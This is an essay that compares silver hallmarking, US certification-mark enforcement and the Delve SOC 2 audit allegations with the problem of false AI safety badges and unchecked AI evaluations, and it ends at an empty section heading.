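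An assay office's guide for antique dealers is unlikely to list the office's own failings, such as empty issue. The offices charge for their work, and some run sub-offices on manufacturers' premises. They also pay the whole budget of the Council that supervises them. The King's Assay Master oversees annual inspections, and the Council re-examines sub-offices every five years.

Most of the frauds that the Goldsmiths describe misrepresent a piece's age rather than its purity. Until the mid-19th century, few people cared how old a piece of silver was, and owners often melted it down when fashions changed. In 1853 Octavius Morgan published the first successful key to London's date letters, and demand for antiques later outran supply. The date letter, which was meant to identify an official, could now raise the price of a piece of silver. Collectors were relying on the mark for something its issuer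 hadn't designed it to show, as shoppers did with TRUSTe's privacy seal.

### Lyon and Twinam

In July 1898, police and assay officers searched the premises of Reuben Lyon, a London silver dealer, and seized more than 300 pieces of modern silver with false antique marks. The Goldsmiths' Company never prosecuted Lyon for forgery. *The Peter Ashley-Russell fakes & forgeries case*, published by the Company, is wrong about him when it says that he and a silversmith named Charles Twinam "were found guilty of forging silver in the 1890s".

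Jesse Collings, speaking for the Home Office in February 1899, explained that the Company's lawyer had advised that there was too little evidence that Lyon knew the marks were false, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates. The Company therefore used a law that let it recover £10 from a dealer for each false piece. Lyon said he couldn't pay the bill of more than £3,000, but he eventually did, and he left the trade.

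Sir Stafford Northcote, the MP who had raised the case, wanted to know why Lyon had got off with a private fine when other offenders had gone to prison. He listed four men convicted in 1897 and 1898, with sentences from 12 months to five years. Forging a hallmark carried a sentence of up to 14 years. Downes suggests that this severity was part of the problem, because juries were often unwilling to convict, so the Company usually settled for the £10 penalty.

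The case against Twinam was stronger. In March 1899 police arrested him outside his house in Holloway, and he told them he knew nothing about any dies. One of the keys he was carrying opened a kitchen cupboard, where police found a padlocked box of punches for the lion, the leopard's head and old date letters. The house also contained a large stock of silver with false marks, including 222 spoons. According to the transcript in *The Trial of Charles Twinam, Silversmith*, he testified that a travelling dealer had left the punches with him about 14 years earlier and never come back, but some still had moist oil on them. The jury convicted him of possessing the punches with intent to defraud, and he got five years' penal servitude.

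The fraud could have ended sooner. About four years before the trial, a pawnbroker sent some of Twinam's silver to be sold and learned that the marks were forged. The pawnbroker confronted Twinam, who denied it, and then returned the silver to him.

It is less certain that Twinam made Lyon's stock. The Antiques Trade Gazette's *Lyon and Twinam case 1898* says the court found Twinam guilty of supplying it, but the charge concerned only the punches, and Downes calls him "a possible culprit".

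After the trial, the Goldsmiths printed a booklet showing the false marks and sent it to 600 outlets. Reginald Foster, who analysed the marks that year, found that the forgers had often copied a mark well but put it on the wrong object. One stand, dated 1813, had a mark like the one Peter and Ann Bateman used before they added another set of initials in 1800. Some candlesticks were dated before the maker's mark beside them was registered. A forger had to make the maker, date and style agree, and anyone with access to the old registers could check. Downes cautions that the Goldsmiths' staff worked in haste and knew little about old makers' marks, so they may have condemned some genuine pieces.

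### Peter Ashley-Russell

Peter Ashley-Russell first went to prison in 1986, for 21 months, after a gold spoon and fork that he had made were sold at Christie's as 17th-century work for £48,000. In 2002 two auction houses and a dealer submitted ten suspect pieces to experts at the Goldsmiths' Company. Police raided his east London house five years later and found a silversmith's workshop in a bedroom. He admitted making false punches, 53 of them according to the Goldsmiths' Company's *Counterfeit cases* and 55 according to the Antiques Trade Gazette's *Biggest silver forger in decades brought to justice*.

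On 25 September 2008, Snaresbrook Crown Court sentenced Peter Ashley-Russell to three years in prison over 39 faked pieces. The index in the London Assay Office's *Information on the case relating to Peter Ashley-Russell* illustrates 40 pieces, some of them unfinished. The Goldsmiths' papers list the charges under the "Forgery Act 2006", which does not exist. The intended Act may be the Fraud Act 2006 or the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981.

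The 39 pieces were worth about £20,000, or roughly £500 each. Charles Truman suggests in *Counterfeit cases* that Ashley-Russell may have chosen cheap pieces to avoid attention. Ashley-Russell also sold online, where a photograph would not have shown that the marks were false. Even an expert who handled one of his spoons might not have suspected it, because the similarities in the engraving and marks became obvious only when several were side by side. He probably made about 450 pieces. The police didn't seek a court order for his eBay and PayPal records, because of the cost and delay, and many of the fakes may still be in circulation.

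### How the Antique Plate Committee decides

The Goldsmiths set up the Antique Plate Committee, now called the Goldsmiths' Hallmark Authentication Committee, in 1939 to judge suspect silver. Its dozen or so members include dealers, restorers, academics and collectors, and meet four times a year. According to the London Assay Office's *Goldsmiths' Hallmark Authentication Committee*, they usually rely on the hallmark, expert judgement and analysis of the metal.

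A case from May 2008 shows how these work together. A dealer alerted the committee to an auction of more than 120 bosun's calls, the whistles that sailors use to pipe officers aboard. Finding three or four together would have been normal. Two of the whistles had the mark of Paul Storr, a famous silversmith not known for making them. Two members of the committee examined the marks and found a workman's mark that belonged on cutlery. They concluded that someone had cut most of the hallmarked strips from old dessert knives and built whistles around them. The auction house cancelled the sale. The London office tested the metal and found that the strips were as old as their hallmarks, but the rest of each suspect whistle was modern.

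For these tests, the office compares the composition of a small sample with that of silver of known date, and compares the marks with genuine ones in its archive. If the committee finds a mark false, the office cancels it and can then test and mark the piece as it would a new one. An office that cancels a genuine mark may have to pay damages unless it had reasonable cause to think the mark false. The committee's opinion provides that cause, so the office can cancel a suspect mark with less fear of a lawsuit.

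### What the law forbids

The UK Parliament's *Hallmarking Act 1973* replaced the older hallmarking laws. Under the Act, a trader commits an offence by describing an article without a hallmark as gold, silver or platinum, or by supplying one described that way. The same rules later covered palladium. Some articles are exempt, including silver ones under 7.78 grams.

The Act also covers each of the main frauds. It forbids anyone to counterfeit a punch or mark with intent to deceive, move a mark from one article to another, or sell an article knowing its mark is counterfeit. Knowingly possessing such an article without a lawful excuse is also a crime. These offences carry up to ten years in prison.

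With a few small exceptions, anyone who alters or repairs a hallmarked article needs an assay office's written consent. For example, a restorer may add up to 5 grams of silver to an old piece without consent if this doesn't increase its weight by more than half or change what it is for. An improperly altered article counts as unhallmarked even if the marks are still there, so a trader who sells it as silver commits an offence.

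Dealers must also display a notice explaining the marks, which helps customers read a hallmark and see when one is missing. A customer who sees a heavy "silver" bracelet with no hallmark has good reason to be suspicious, whereas a missing voluntary AI badge may mean only that the vendor never applied for one.

### A £600 fine for £106,050 of silver

In February 2026 the owner of Little Swan, a jewellery business in London's Camden Market, pleaded guilty to four breaches of the Hallmarking Act. Trading Standards had seized more than 900 pieces of unhallmarked silver jewellery, worth £106,050, after investigators made undercover purchases. According to The Goldsmiths' Company's *Camden Market trader pleads guilty to £100,000 of illegal silver*, the fine was £600. With the surcharge and costs, the owner had to pay £2,028.87, less than 2% of the silver's value.

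This was the third successful prosecution from Operation Stamping It Out, which began in 2023 to teach retailers the law and enforce it. Its inspectors had visited 311 retailers by mid-2025 and found more than 75% of them in breach, according to the London Assay Office's *London Trading Standards win 2025 Touchstone Award for “Stamping Out” hallmarking infractions*. Most of those in breach had simply failed to display the notice. The project used intelligence reports, so the shops it visited may have been worse than average. Still, if so many shops don't display the notice, many customers never see an explanation of the marks.

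The London Assay Office pays for the project. It has a commercial interest in getting more silver hallmarked, but public money is scarce. The British Hallmarking Council says that funding for Trading Standards has fallen by more than half in a decade, and that officers have more urgent priorities, such as dangerous e-bike batteries. The assay offices are short of money too. They marked 34.8 million articles in 2001 and 8 million in 2024, a decline the Council attributes to causes including Brexit, changing tastes, the price of gold and online fraud. Because the offices fund the Council, the decline also leaves less money for supervision.

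Online sales are the largest gap. Enforcing the 1973 Act depends on proving that someone possessed an article for sale, and an online marketplace can argue that it only connects buyers with sellers. The UK Assay Offices (2025) asked the business secretary in an open letter to make marketplaces jointly responsible for what they list. The government had already announced a review of the Council in March 2025, whose options included abolishing it.

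### How far the comparison with AI goes

A hallmark works because a metal's purity is a single number that doesn't change by itself and that any competent laboratory can measure again. If two laboratories disagree about a spoon, a third can settle the matter. The possibility of retesting also limits what a forger can gain by lying about purity.

An AI agent's safety is much harder to measure. METR could give only a wide range even for one fairly well-defined ability, the length of task a model can complete. Safety also depends on where a customer uses the agent. A billing agent that is harmless when it can only explain charges may be dangerous once it can open patients' records.

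An AI agent is also less stable than a piece of silver. A silversmith who alters a teapot has to cut or solder it, which usually leaves traces, but a vendor can replace the model inside an agent overnight without the customer noticing.

An AI system is also harder to retest. The London office could test the bosun's calls because it physically had them, but the hospital manager can only query a service that the vendor controls.

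Evaluating an AI system is more like judging the age of antique silver than measuring its purity. No single test can establish a piece's age, so the committee combines records, expert judgement and laboratory results, much as a good AI evaluator combines several kinds of evidence. But the committee can also compare a suspect piece with centuries of reliably dated silver. AI evaluators have few systems with a long, well-documented safety record, and new models may differ from all of them. The evaluators' conclusions therefore deserve less confidence than the committee's.

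Several of hallmarking's defences don't depend on metal. Forgers made mistakes because the facts in a hallmark had to agree with one another and with a register. An AI certificate could likewise name the tester, the exact version tested, the date and the scope of the test, with a matching entry on the tester's website. A vendor could still copy a genuine certificate, but a buyer could compare its details with the product on sale.

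The rule on alterations would also be useful because it puts the burden on whoever makes the change. A certificate could lapse whenever a vendor changed the agent without the issuer's consent. It would be hard to decide which changes are too small to matter. The Act can allow 5 grams of silver, but AI has no equivalent unit, and a short round of extra training might make an agent much more willing to disclose records. The issuer would probably have to exempt changes by type, such as a new colour scheme, and retest the agent after any other change.

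Lyon's case shows the risk of relying only on severe penalties for deliberate fraud. A vendor caught with a false badge can say that a marketing agency supplied it, just as a dealer could say he had bought his silver in good faith. A fixed penalty for each false badge, with no need to prove intent, would remove that defence. It would sometimes punish an honest mistake, so it should be moderate, but still large enough to deter vendors. The £10 penalties drove Lyon out of business, whereas a fine like the one in Camden is unlikely to worry a trader who expects few inspections.

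The easiest defence to copy is the Goldsmiths' practice of publishing the forgeries they find. They did this after the Twinam trial and again after Ashley-Russell's, so that dealers could recognise pieces still on the market. An AI evaluator could keep a public list of false uses of its name, giving the vendor, wording and date of each. It would also need a way for customers to report suspicious badges, because a false badge, like one of Ashley-Russell's spoons, may look convincing until someone compares it with others.

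## How are certification marks protected against counterfeits?

In the United States, an organisation that tests other people's products can use trademark law to stop false uses of its name. The law has a special category, the certification mark, for signs that a product has been checked.

### A mark for other people's products

A *certification mark* is a word, name or symbol that its owner lets others use to certify something about their goods or services, such as quality, accuracy or place of origin. An ordinary trademark identifies the company a product comes from. *Certification mark applications*, a guide from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), describes a dishwasher with two logos. The LG logo identifies the manufacturer. The ENERGY STAR logo belongs to the Environmental Protection Agency, which doesn't make dishwashers but certifies that this one met certain standards.

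Because the definition includes services, an AI agent that a hospital uses over the internet could have a certification mark. The U.S. Code gives these marks much the same protection as trademarks if the owner exercises "legitimate control" over their use. An owner that doesn't can lose its registration. Under the U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration*, the FTC or anyone who believes the registration harms them can apply to cancel it at any time on four grounds.

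| Ground for cancellation | An invented AI example |
|---|---|
| The owner doesn't control the mark's use, or can't legitimately do so | An evaluator ignores vendors that put its badge on untested agents |
| The owner produces or markets goods or services that carry the mark | A developer certifies its own model along with its rivals' |
| The owner allows uses other than certifying | An evaluator lets a sponsor display the badge as thanks for a donation |
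| The owner discriminates by refusing to certify someone who meets the standard | An evaluator rejects a sound agent because a major client sells a competing one |

The owner may still advertise its programme and the products that pass, as long as it doesn't make or sell them. AIUC sells insurance to the vendors it certifies, but it would probably comply with this rule because it doesn't sell their agents. The rule therefore removes one conflict of interest but not others.

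### Customs seizure and the gas canisters

Many of the leading cases concern UL, an American safety-testing organisation founded in 1894. Manufacturers send product samples to UL, and if the samples meet its standards for fire and electrical safety, UL lets the manufacturer put the UL mark on the product.

If a certifier records its mark with US Customs, officers can seize imports that carry the mark falsely. *Keeping Promises*, a guide to enforcing certification marks, calls this the most cost-effective remedy (Heavner and Segers, 2025).

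On 19 January 2017, a company called ICCS imported 56,616 butane gas canisters with a PREMIUM label and the UL mark. UL had certified the manufacturer's basic canister in 2001 and had approved another ICCS version of it, called US BUTANE. ICCS's contract allowed it to use the mark on a new version only after UL confirmed that any differences were superficial. ICCS didn't apply for approval of PREMIUM until after the canisters arrived, and UL approved it on 8 February.

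Customs ordered ICCS to return the canisters anyway. ICCS handed over 29,008, which Customs seized. The other 27,608 had presumably been sold, and Customs charged ICCS $41,412 for them, or $1.50 each.

In *ICCS USA Corporation v. United States* (2020), ICCS argued that PREMIUM was the same canister with a different label and that its late application for UL approval had harmed nobody. The Federal Circuit disagreed. The mark was counterfeit because it implied that UL had approved this model when, on the day the canisters arrived, it hadn't. Later approval couldn't change that. The contract also left it to UL to decide which differences between models were superficial, and Customs had no way to compare them itself.

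The legal meaning of "counterfeit" is thus wider than the everyday one. ICCS was a UL customer that put a real UL mark on a product UL hadn't checked. In the terms used for AI badges, it had transferred a real sign. The Federal Circuit cited an earlier case about clock radios from a factory in China. UL had inspected the factory, but the importer's contract was changed to cover only a factory in Chicago, and the inspections stopped. After that, radios from the Chinese factory with the UL mark were counterfeit, even though the factory had previously made them with UL's permission.

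UL had a good reason to refuse a settlement, even though it was willing to approve the seized canisters within three weeks. Customs had offered to settle if UL would accept the earlier use of its mark, but UL objected that others could then copy the mark "with impunity" and still rescue their goods if Customs caught them. If importers could apply after being caught, they would have to pay for certification only when that happened, so few would have a financial reason to apply first.

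### Hoverboards certified before there was a standard

Customs can seize only imported goods that its officers notice. For goods already in the country, a certifier can ask a federal court for a seizure order without telling the seller. Because the seller has no chance to reply, the certifier must show, among other things, where the goods are, that it faces immediate and irreparable harm, and that the seller would hide or destroy the goods if warned.

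UL couldn't meet this test in its case against Space Chariot, a California company that sold hoverboards. In January 2016 the company's website displayed the UL mark and the words "ALL Space Chariots are UL CE FCC RoHS Safety Certified". UL announced its first safety standard for hoverboards in February and didn't certify any until May.

According to the Central District of California's *UL LLC v. The Space Chariot Inc. et al* (2017), UL emailed Space Chariot on 26 April and told it to stop. The same day, the company's founder, Kevin Walker, asked his supplier whether its hoverboards were UL certified and learned that the supplier was still applying. The supplier received a certificate on 30 June. But Walker kept asking for uncertified boards, and Space Chariot continued to claim on its website that all its boards were certified.

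UL sued in November and asked for a seizure order, which the judge refused the same day. UL had given no evidence that Space Chariot would move, hide or destroy the boards, and hadn't established immediate injury. Heavner and Segers think UL would probably have got the order if it had tested some boards and shown that they were dangerous or didn't meet its standard. That is a lot to require of a certifier, which may have to pay for the tests itself because the seller never submitted the product.

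The judge did issue a temporary restraining order two weeks later. The parties then agreed to an injunction that barred the defendants from using UL's marks and from dispersing their assets. In April 2017 the judge held the defendants in contempt for breaking parts of both orders, including by failing to account fully for their assets.

### Orders to stop

An injunction is easier to get than a seizure order because the seller can argue against it. To get a preliminary injunction, which applies until the trial, the certifier has to show that it will probably win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that both the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an order.

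USA-Halal Chamber of Commerce, which certifies that meat meets Islamic requirements, won such an order in 2019 against a former client, Best Choice Meats. Best Choice had stopped sending the monthly production reports that its licence required, so USA-Halal ended the licence in September 2018. Best Choice said it had destroyed its certificate, but in May 2019 USA-Halal found the certificate on Best Choice's website and a nearly identical version of USA-Halal's crescent moon logo on the company's packaging.

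Best Choice pointed out that its moon was at a different angle and that the letter H had squarer lines. It also said that another body now certified its meat as halal. The court thought ordinary shoppers wouldn't notice the differences in design (Heavner and Esquenet, 2019, *Duel by Moonlight*). USA-Halal didn't have to prove that the meat broke its rules, only that it might, since this would damage the reputation of the whole certification programme.

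The court ordered Best Choice to stop using both logos, but let it sell the meat it had already packaged. It also required USA-Halal to post a $95,000 bond to cover Best Choice's losses if USA-Halal lost at trial. A small certifier might struggle to find that much money, even with a strong case.

A certifier can get a permanent injunction after it has proved its case. Heavner and Segers describe one that the National Examining Board of Ocularists won in 2024 against Adkins, a maker of artificial eyes who had let his certification lapse but kept calling himself certified. Adkins forged a certificate when a Medicare inspector visited his office. He argued that an injunction was unnecessary because he no longer had any "need or desire" to associate himself with the board. The court granted it anyway, because he was still calling himself a "Certified Ocularist" after the case had begun and his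 lawyer couldn't say that he had stopped for good.

An injunction doesn't always stop false claims of certification. Heavner and Segers also describe a radiographer named Cox who falsely claimed certifications, settled a lawsuit by promising to stop, and then did it again. In the second case, he had to pay the certifier's legal fees of $14,215.

### Damages when the certifier lost nothing

Certifiers usually can't claim lost sales when their mark is counterfeited, as most trademark owners can. They don't sell the product, and a fake mark on one company's goods is unlikely to make another company give up its certification. They can ask for the seller's profits instead, but they have to show how much of the profit came from the mark. A court can triple damages for deliberate copying, but this doesn't help a certifier that can't prove any loss.

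A certifier can sometimes recover the fees that a seller who used a false mark would have paid for a genuine certificate. These fees are usually less than the cost of a lawsuit, and they do not account for most of the harm from false marks, which falls on buyers and on honest sellers whose real marks lose value.

Congress dealt with this problem by letting the owner of a counterfeited mark choose *statutory damages*, which don't require proof of loss. A court can award between $1,000 and $200,000 for each counterfeit mark on each type of goods or services, or up to $2 million if the copying was wilful.

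UL asked for $2 million from Space Chariot. The Central District of California found the copying wilful but called that amount a "windfall" and awarded $1 million.

UL received less in *UL LLC v. American Energy Products, LLC et al* (Northern District of Illinois, 2019), a case about Sky Blue butane canisters. The maker, American Energy Products, had applied for certification but used the UL mark before UL's first inspection. It sold at least $634,460 worth of the canisters, for a profit of about $127,000 by its own figures. The company settled, and the judge ordered its former chief executive, Jude Shao, to pay $500,000 personally.

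### When does faking pay?

For a vendor that cares only about money, a fake mark is worth using if

gain > chance of being caught × loss if caught.

Suppose a vendor can earn an extra $60,000 by putting a false badge on a defective billing agent, roughly the gain in the earlier example of a market with 50 sound agents. If it has a 5% chance of being caught and having to pay $1 million, its expected loss is $50,000, so faking the badge is profitable. If the evaluator doubles that chance to 10%, the expected loss rises to $100,000, which is more than the gain. The break-even chance is the gain divided by the loss if caught.

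| What the vendor would pay if caught | Chance of being caught at which a $60,000 gain stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $2 million, the most for wilful copying | 3% |
| $1 million, as in Space Chariot's case | 6% |
| $200,000, the most if the copying wasn't wilful | 30% |
| $50,000, because the vendor has no more money | Never, even if it is sure to be caught |

The last row shows a serious problem for certifiers, which is that a judgment doesn't guarantee payment. The day before the judge's ruling, Walker and another Space Chariot defendant notified the court that they had filed for bankruptcy. The judge later held both of them liable for the $1 million, according to Lexis Legal News (2017). Shao's case shows one way to make faking more expensive, since a manager who may have to pay personally can't avoid the loss by letting the company fail.

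Statutory damages can also fail to deter large sellers. The limit depends on the number of marks and types of product, so it is the same whether a vendor sells an agent to one hospital or to 50. A vendor that gains $3 million from 50 hospitals, at $60,000 each, wouldn't be deterred even if it were certain to pay $2 million in damages. But a seller with that many customers is more likely to be caught, and the certifier could try to recover the seller's profits instead.

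People don't always do this calculation well. Walker's text messages suggest that uncertified hoverboards cost him $190 each and that he had been paying $200 for all his boards. If he saved only $10 a board, he would have needed to sell 100,000 to cover a $1 million judgment. He may have made much more from extra sales, but Space Chariot didn't provide complete records. He may also have expected to get away with it.

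### Stolen labels that pass every test

Because the law limits damages, certifiers also try to make fakes easier to catch. UL publishes a directory of the models it has certified. On the day ICCS's canisters arrived, the directory listed US BUTANE but not PREMIUM, so anyone who checked it could have found the problem without testing a canister. Certifiers can also give customs officers manuals and training on recognising genuine marks.

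UL also warns the public about fakes. On 31 July 2026, UL Solutions (2026), as the company is now called, announced that it had found counterfeit marks on YUK pipe fittings for fire sprinklers. It described the markings and advised building inspectors and fire protection professionals to remove the fittings immediately. UL hadn't evaluated the fittings and didn't know whether they met any safety requirements. Removing them was still sensible, because a weak sprinkler fitting might go unnoticed until a fire.

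For some products, UL issues holographic labels with serial numbers. The hologram makes a label hard to copy, but thieves can steal genuine ones. UL (2016) reported that 1,000 labels for portable lamps had disappeared from an authorised factory in China. It warned that they were genuine and "will pass all security detection analysis." People could identify them only by their serial numbers, which UL published. UL (2018) issued a similar warning after a manufacturing site in China lost 1,000 labels for electric signs.

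A hologram can show that a label is genuine, but a genuine label can be stuck on a lamp that UL never tested. To catch this, someone has to compare the serial number and the product with UL's records. Few shoppers will do this for a lamp, though a retailer buying thousands might. The Goldsmiths limited the damage from a stolen punch by destroying each year's date punch, but a thief can keep using a stolen label as long as buyers don't check the number.

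### Truthful mentions of a certifier

A vendor whose product passed a test should be able to say so, and journalists and critics need to be able to name the tester. US courts call this *nominative use*, using a mark to refer to its owner or to the owner's product or service. Space Chariot also tried this defence, but the judge rejected it because the company had advertised UL certification before its supplier had any.

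The defence is harder to judge when the person really is certified. Courts have published few decisions about certification marks, according to Dorsey's *How to Infringe a Certification Mark* (2016), so a dispute over the CISSP qualification has been influential. The non-profit (ISC)2 awards it to information security professionals who pass its exam and meet its other standards. Security University, which ran courses for the exam, advertised one of its instructors, Clement Dupuis, as a "Master CISSP". (ISC)2 complained that this suggested a higher level of certification. The company's founder replied that Dupuis was a male teacher and "thus he is a Master according to the dictionary."

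The trial judge ruled for Security University, because nobody would be confused about who was offering the courses. The appeal court sent the case back in the Second Circuit's *International Information Systems Security Certification Consortium, Inc. v. Security University, LLC* (2016). It held that an advertisement can also mislead people about whether the certifier sponsors or endorses something, and that someone with a genuine certificate can still infringe the mark. Courts in that circuit must therefore weigh their usual eight factors for confusion and ask three more questions:

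- Is the mark necessary to identify the product or service?
- Did the advertiser use only as much of the mark as it needed?
- Did the advertiser do anything to suggest the certifier's endorsement, or misdescribe the relationship between them?

The Second Circuit didn't decide whether "Master CISSP" broke the law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Security University, LLC v. International Information Systems Security Certification Consortium, Inc*.

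Critics think the ruling makes it riskier to refer to a mark truthfully. *Second Circuit Muddies The Trademark Nominative Use Doctrine*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that people who refer to a mark for legitimate reasons need clear rules and a cheap way to end a lawsuit, and that the decision provides neither. The concern is reasonable because an eleven-factor test is expensive to argue. A small AI vendor might remove an accurate statement about an evaluation if the evaluator's lawyers objected.

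But the trial judge's approach would have allowed many overstatements. When HireVue quoted ORCAA's audit too broadly, the quotation was misleading about what ORCAA had approved, but nobody was confused about who made the software or wrote the audit. The Second Circuit's third question covers something close to confusion about approval. Under it, a seller should easily be able to say "METR tested version 3 of this agent in May, and its report is here" if that is true, but probably couldn't put "METR-approved" and METR's logo beside the price.

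### What an AI evaluator would need

To use these remedies, an AI evaluator would first have to register a mark, because the law defines a counterfeit as a copy of a registered one. It would also need a standard that products can pass. These requirements suit a scheme like AIUC-1 better than an evaluator like METR, which publishes findings about particular models and doesn't award a badge. METR could still try to protect its name as an ordinary trademark.

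The evaluator's contract would have to specify which version of a product may carry the mark and who decides whether a new version is different enough to need another test. The US government won the ICCS case largely because ICCS's contract reserved that decision for UL. Without such a clause, an AI vendor could argue, as ICCS did, that its new model is the old one with a different label. The evaluator would also need a public directory of approved versions, with dates, to prove what it had authorised when the badge appeared.

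The mark's owner would also have to be willing to sue, because, as Heavner and Segers note, a court has ruled that only the owner of a certification mark can sue over its misuse. An honest vendor that loses sales to a rival with a false badge therefore can't bring this kind of case. UL has so many customers that suing one canister maker puts little of its business at risk. An evaluator of frontier models works with only a few developers and often relies on them for access, so it could lose much of its future work by suing one.

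Seizure at the border doesn't work for most AI products. A hospital in Ohio can use an agent that runs on a server abroad without anything passing through customs. Officers could still seize a robot or a toy with a false AI safety mark on its box, but not a download. A court seizure wouldn't help much either, because there may be no goods for US marshals to collect. Even in Space Chariot's case, a seizure wouldn't have removed the false marks UL found, because they were on web pages. The hoverboard UL's investigator bought had no UL mark.

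Injunctions and statutory damages work as well against a counterfeit mark on a website as against one on a box. An injunction may work better online, because a vendor can delete a badge in minutes, whereas Best Choice needed time to use up old packaging. But a vendor with no staff or money in the United States might ignore an American court. If it sold canisters, Customs could still stop the next shipment. For software, the nearest substitute is a careful buyer. A hospital's purchasing department could do what Customs did with the canisters and ask the certifier whether it had authorised its mark on a given version by a given date.

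Certification-mark law offers little protection against a badge from a "safety institute" that the vendor made up, because there is no genuine mark owner who could sue the vendor. It also does little about a real certifier that grants its mark without checking anything. Someone harmed by the registration could ask to cancel it on the ground that the certifier doesn't control the mark, but cancellation alone wouldn't stop the certifier from issuing more certificates. It would also remove the protection of registration, making the badge easier for others to copy.

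## What happens when a real auditor or certifier does not check?

In empty issue, a real auditor signs a report without doing the work. This is the hardest kind of false sign to detect, because the issuer exists, its licence is valid and the certificate names the right product. A customer can expose a forged badge by phoning the auditor, but in this case the call falsely reassures the customer, because the auditor will confirm that the signature is genuine. Even the full report may not reveal the problem, since a template describes a test in the same words whether or not anyone ran it.

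An anonymous writer accused the start-up Delve of running a business on such reports in 2026. Several AI companies were among its customers.

### What a SOC 2 report is

Delve sells software that prepares companies for security audits, above all for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls). A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. It can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets the standards, and only a certified public accountant (CPA) can sign the report. A Type I report covers the design of a company's controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. As Corporate Compliance Insights points out, a Type II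 report was never meant to guarantee security.

The company describes its own system and lists its controls, such as encrypting laptops or deleting the data of customers who leave. The auditor must then choose the tests, examine the evidence and reach a conclusion. The auditor has to be independent for this to work. If the company, or a firm it had hired to get it through the audit, wrote the conclusions, customers would be reading the company's opinion of itself under an accountant's name.

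Few people read these reports. The AICPA restricts them to readers who know enough about the system, so the public usually sees only a badge and a sentence on a website. Demand for the reports is also very high. McKenzie argues in *Delve into compliance theatre* that frameworks like SOC 2 are designed to spread from company to company, which brought in many firms that wanted to comply cheaply.

Dozens of software vendors now serve those firms, and some refer their clients to a network of small accounting firms. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told the Journal of Accountancy that anyone could compare five reports from a high-volume firm and find that only the logo differed. Schellman competes with such firms, but he said this before the Delve affair became public.

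### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT dropouts, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded Delve in 2023. It went through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In late December 2025 several hundred of its clients received an email saying that Delve had left a spreadsheet of confidential audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. In March 2026 a writer using the pseudonym DeepDelver, who claimed to work for one of the clients, published a long investigation titled *Delve* (2026).

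DeepDelver's company had negotiated a SOC 2 package down from $15,000 to $6,000, including a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack). When the company first logged in, it could publish a web page of its security measures before doing any work. The page listed a penetration test and data recovery exercises that, according to DeepDelver, never took place. Delve's software also offered ready-made board minutes, a finished risk assessment and three invented security incidents, and the client only had to accept them.

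The leaked files included 494 SOC 2 reports, most of them drafts, and 493 contained the same clumsy sentence about an "Endpoint Security Solution". This repetition alone proves little, because companies with similar controls could reasonably describe them in the same words.

The test results are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor couldn't test certain controls because the client had no security incidents, significant personnel changes or lost customers to trigger them. If 99 in 100 companies would keep every customer for the three months in question, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. If only 90 in 100 would, the chance would be one in 700 billion.

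Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had supplied its signature, network diagram or business description. One draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and another's licence number inside. DeepDelver also alleges that the "US-based" auditors were certification mills in India with little more than postal addresses in America. If that is true, Delve misled its clients about who they were hiring, though an auditor's location doesn't show whether it did the work.

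DeepDelver is an interested party. By the writer's own account, the company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when they led to false answers to a buyer's questions. The article also overstates some of its claims. Its introduction lists Lovable, which makes an AI app builder, among the clients with identical reports, but the writer later says that a different and more reputable auditor, Prescient Assurance, produced Lovable's report.

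### Delve's denial, and what followed

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied the main accusations.

| Question | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the auditors' conclusions? | Delve did, from a template, before the evidence arrived | Delve provides drafts based on auditors' templates; licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports | The leaked drafts contain conclusions; the auditors' working papers, which would show any testing, are not public |
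| Were the auditors independent? | They signed whatever Delve sent them | They are established, accredited firms, and clients may choose their own | Delve later removed some firms from its network |
| Did Delve supply fake evidence? | Clients accepted records of events that never happened | The documents are templates for clients to correct | Delve supplied pre-written minutes, policies and forms |
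| Were the public security pages true? | Clients could publish them before doing any work | The response does not address this | No independent finding |

The dispute is about what the auditors did between the draft and the final report. Delve is right that standard frameworks produce similar lists of controls, and an auditor can properly start from a template. But facts about a particular client, such as whether it lost a customer, can't come from a template. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports of a company called Ziina and found that the auditor had added only a digital signature. DeepDelver says the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. If so, the auditors either found every pre-written result correct or didn't check the results.

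Delve changed its position over about two weeks. On 20 March it defended its auditors, and four days later it offered clients free re-audits and penetration tests, according to TechInformed. On 3 April the founders blamed a "coordinated smear campaign". The next day they confirmed that Delve and Y Combinator had parted ways, and Kaushik apologised and promised a new network of auditors (Infinity Compliance gives the dates). He said Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, and the company was dropping audit firms it considered substandard, according to Observatorio Global's summary of a TechCrunch report. Delve thus conceded that some of the auditors were poor, but it did not admit fraud.

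StrictlyVC's *High-profile startup Delve faces fraud accusations* noted that Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment in Delve, had apparently already taken down an article explaining it. A reporter contacted all 11 clients named in the investigation, and none of the handful who replied stood by Delve, according to Gazetteer SF's *Doomsday for Delve*. Investors and clients may distance themselves from an accused company for self-protection, so these reactions are weak evidence about the audits.

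Besides Lovable, DeepDelver named the AI companies Bland, Cluely and Browser Use as Delve clients. LiteLLM, whose software connects developers to more than 100 AI models, had used Delve for two certifications, according to Digital Today. On 24 March, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM's package that could steal passwords and cloud credentials. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM traced the attack to a compromised security scanner that it used when building its releases. There is no public evidence that a stricter audit would have prevented the attack.

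LiteLLM decided to recertify with Delve's rival Vanta and choose its own auditor. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced that an independent auditor had since validated the result. A customer who looked only for the words "SOC 2 Type 2" on the company's website would not have been able to tell the old report from the new one.

### The official response

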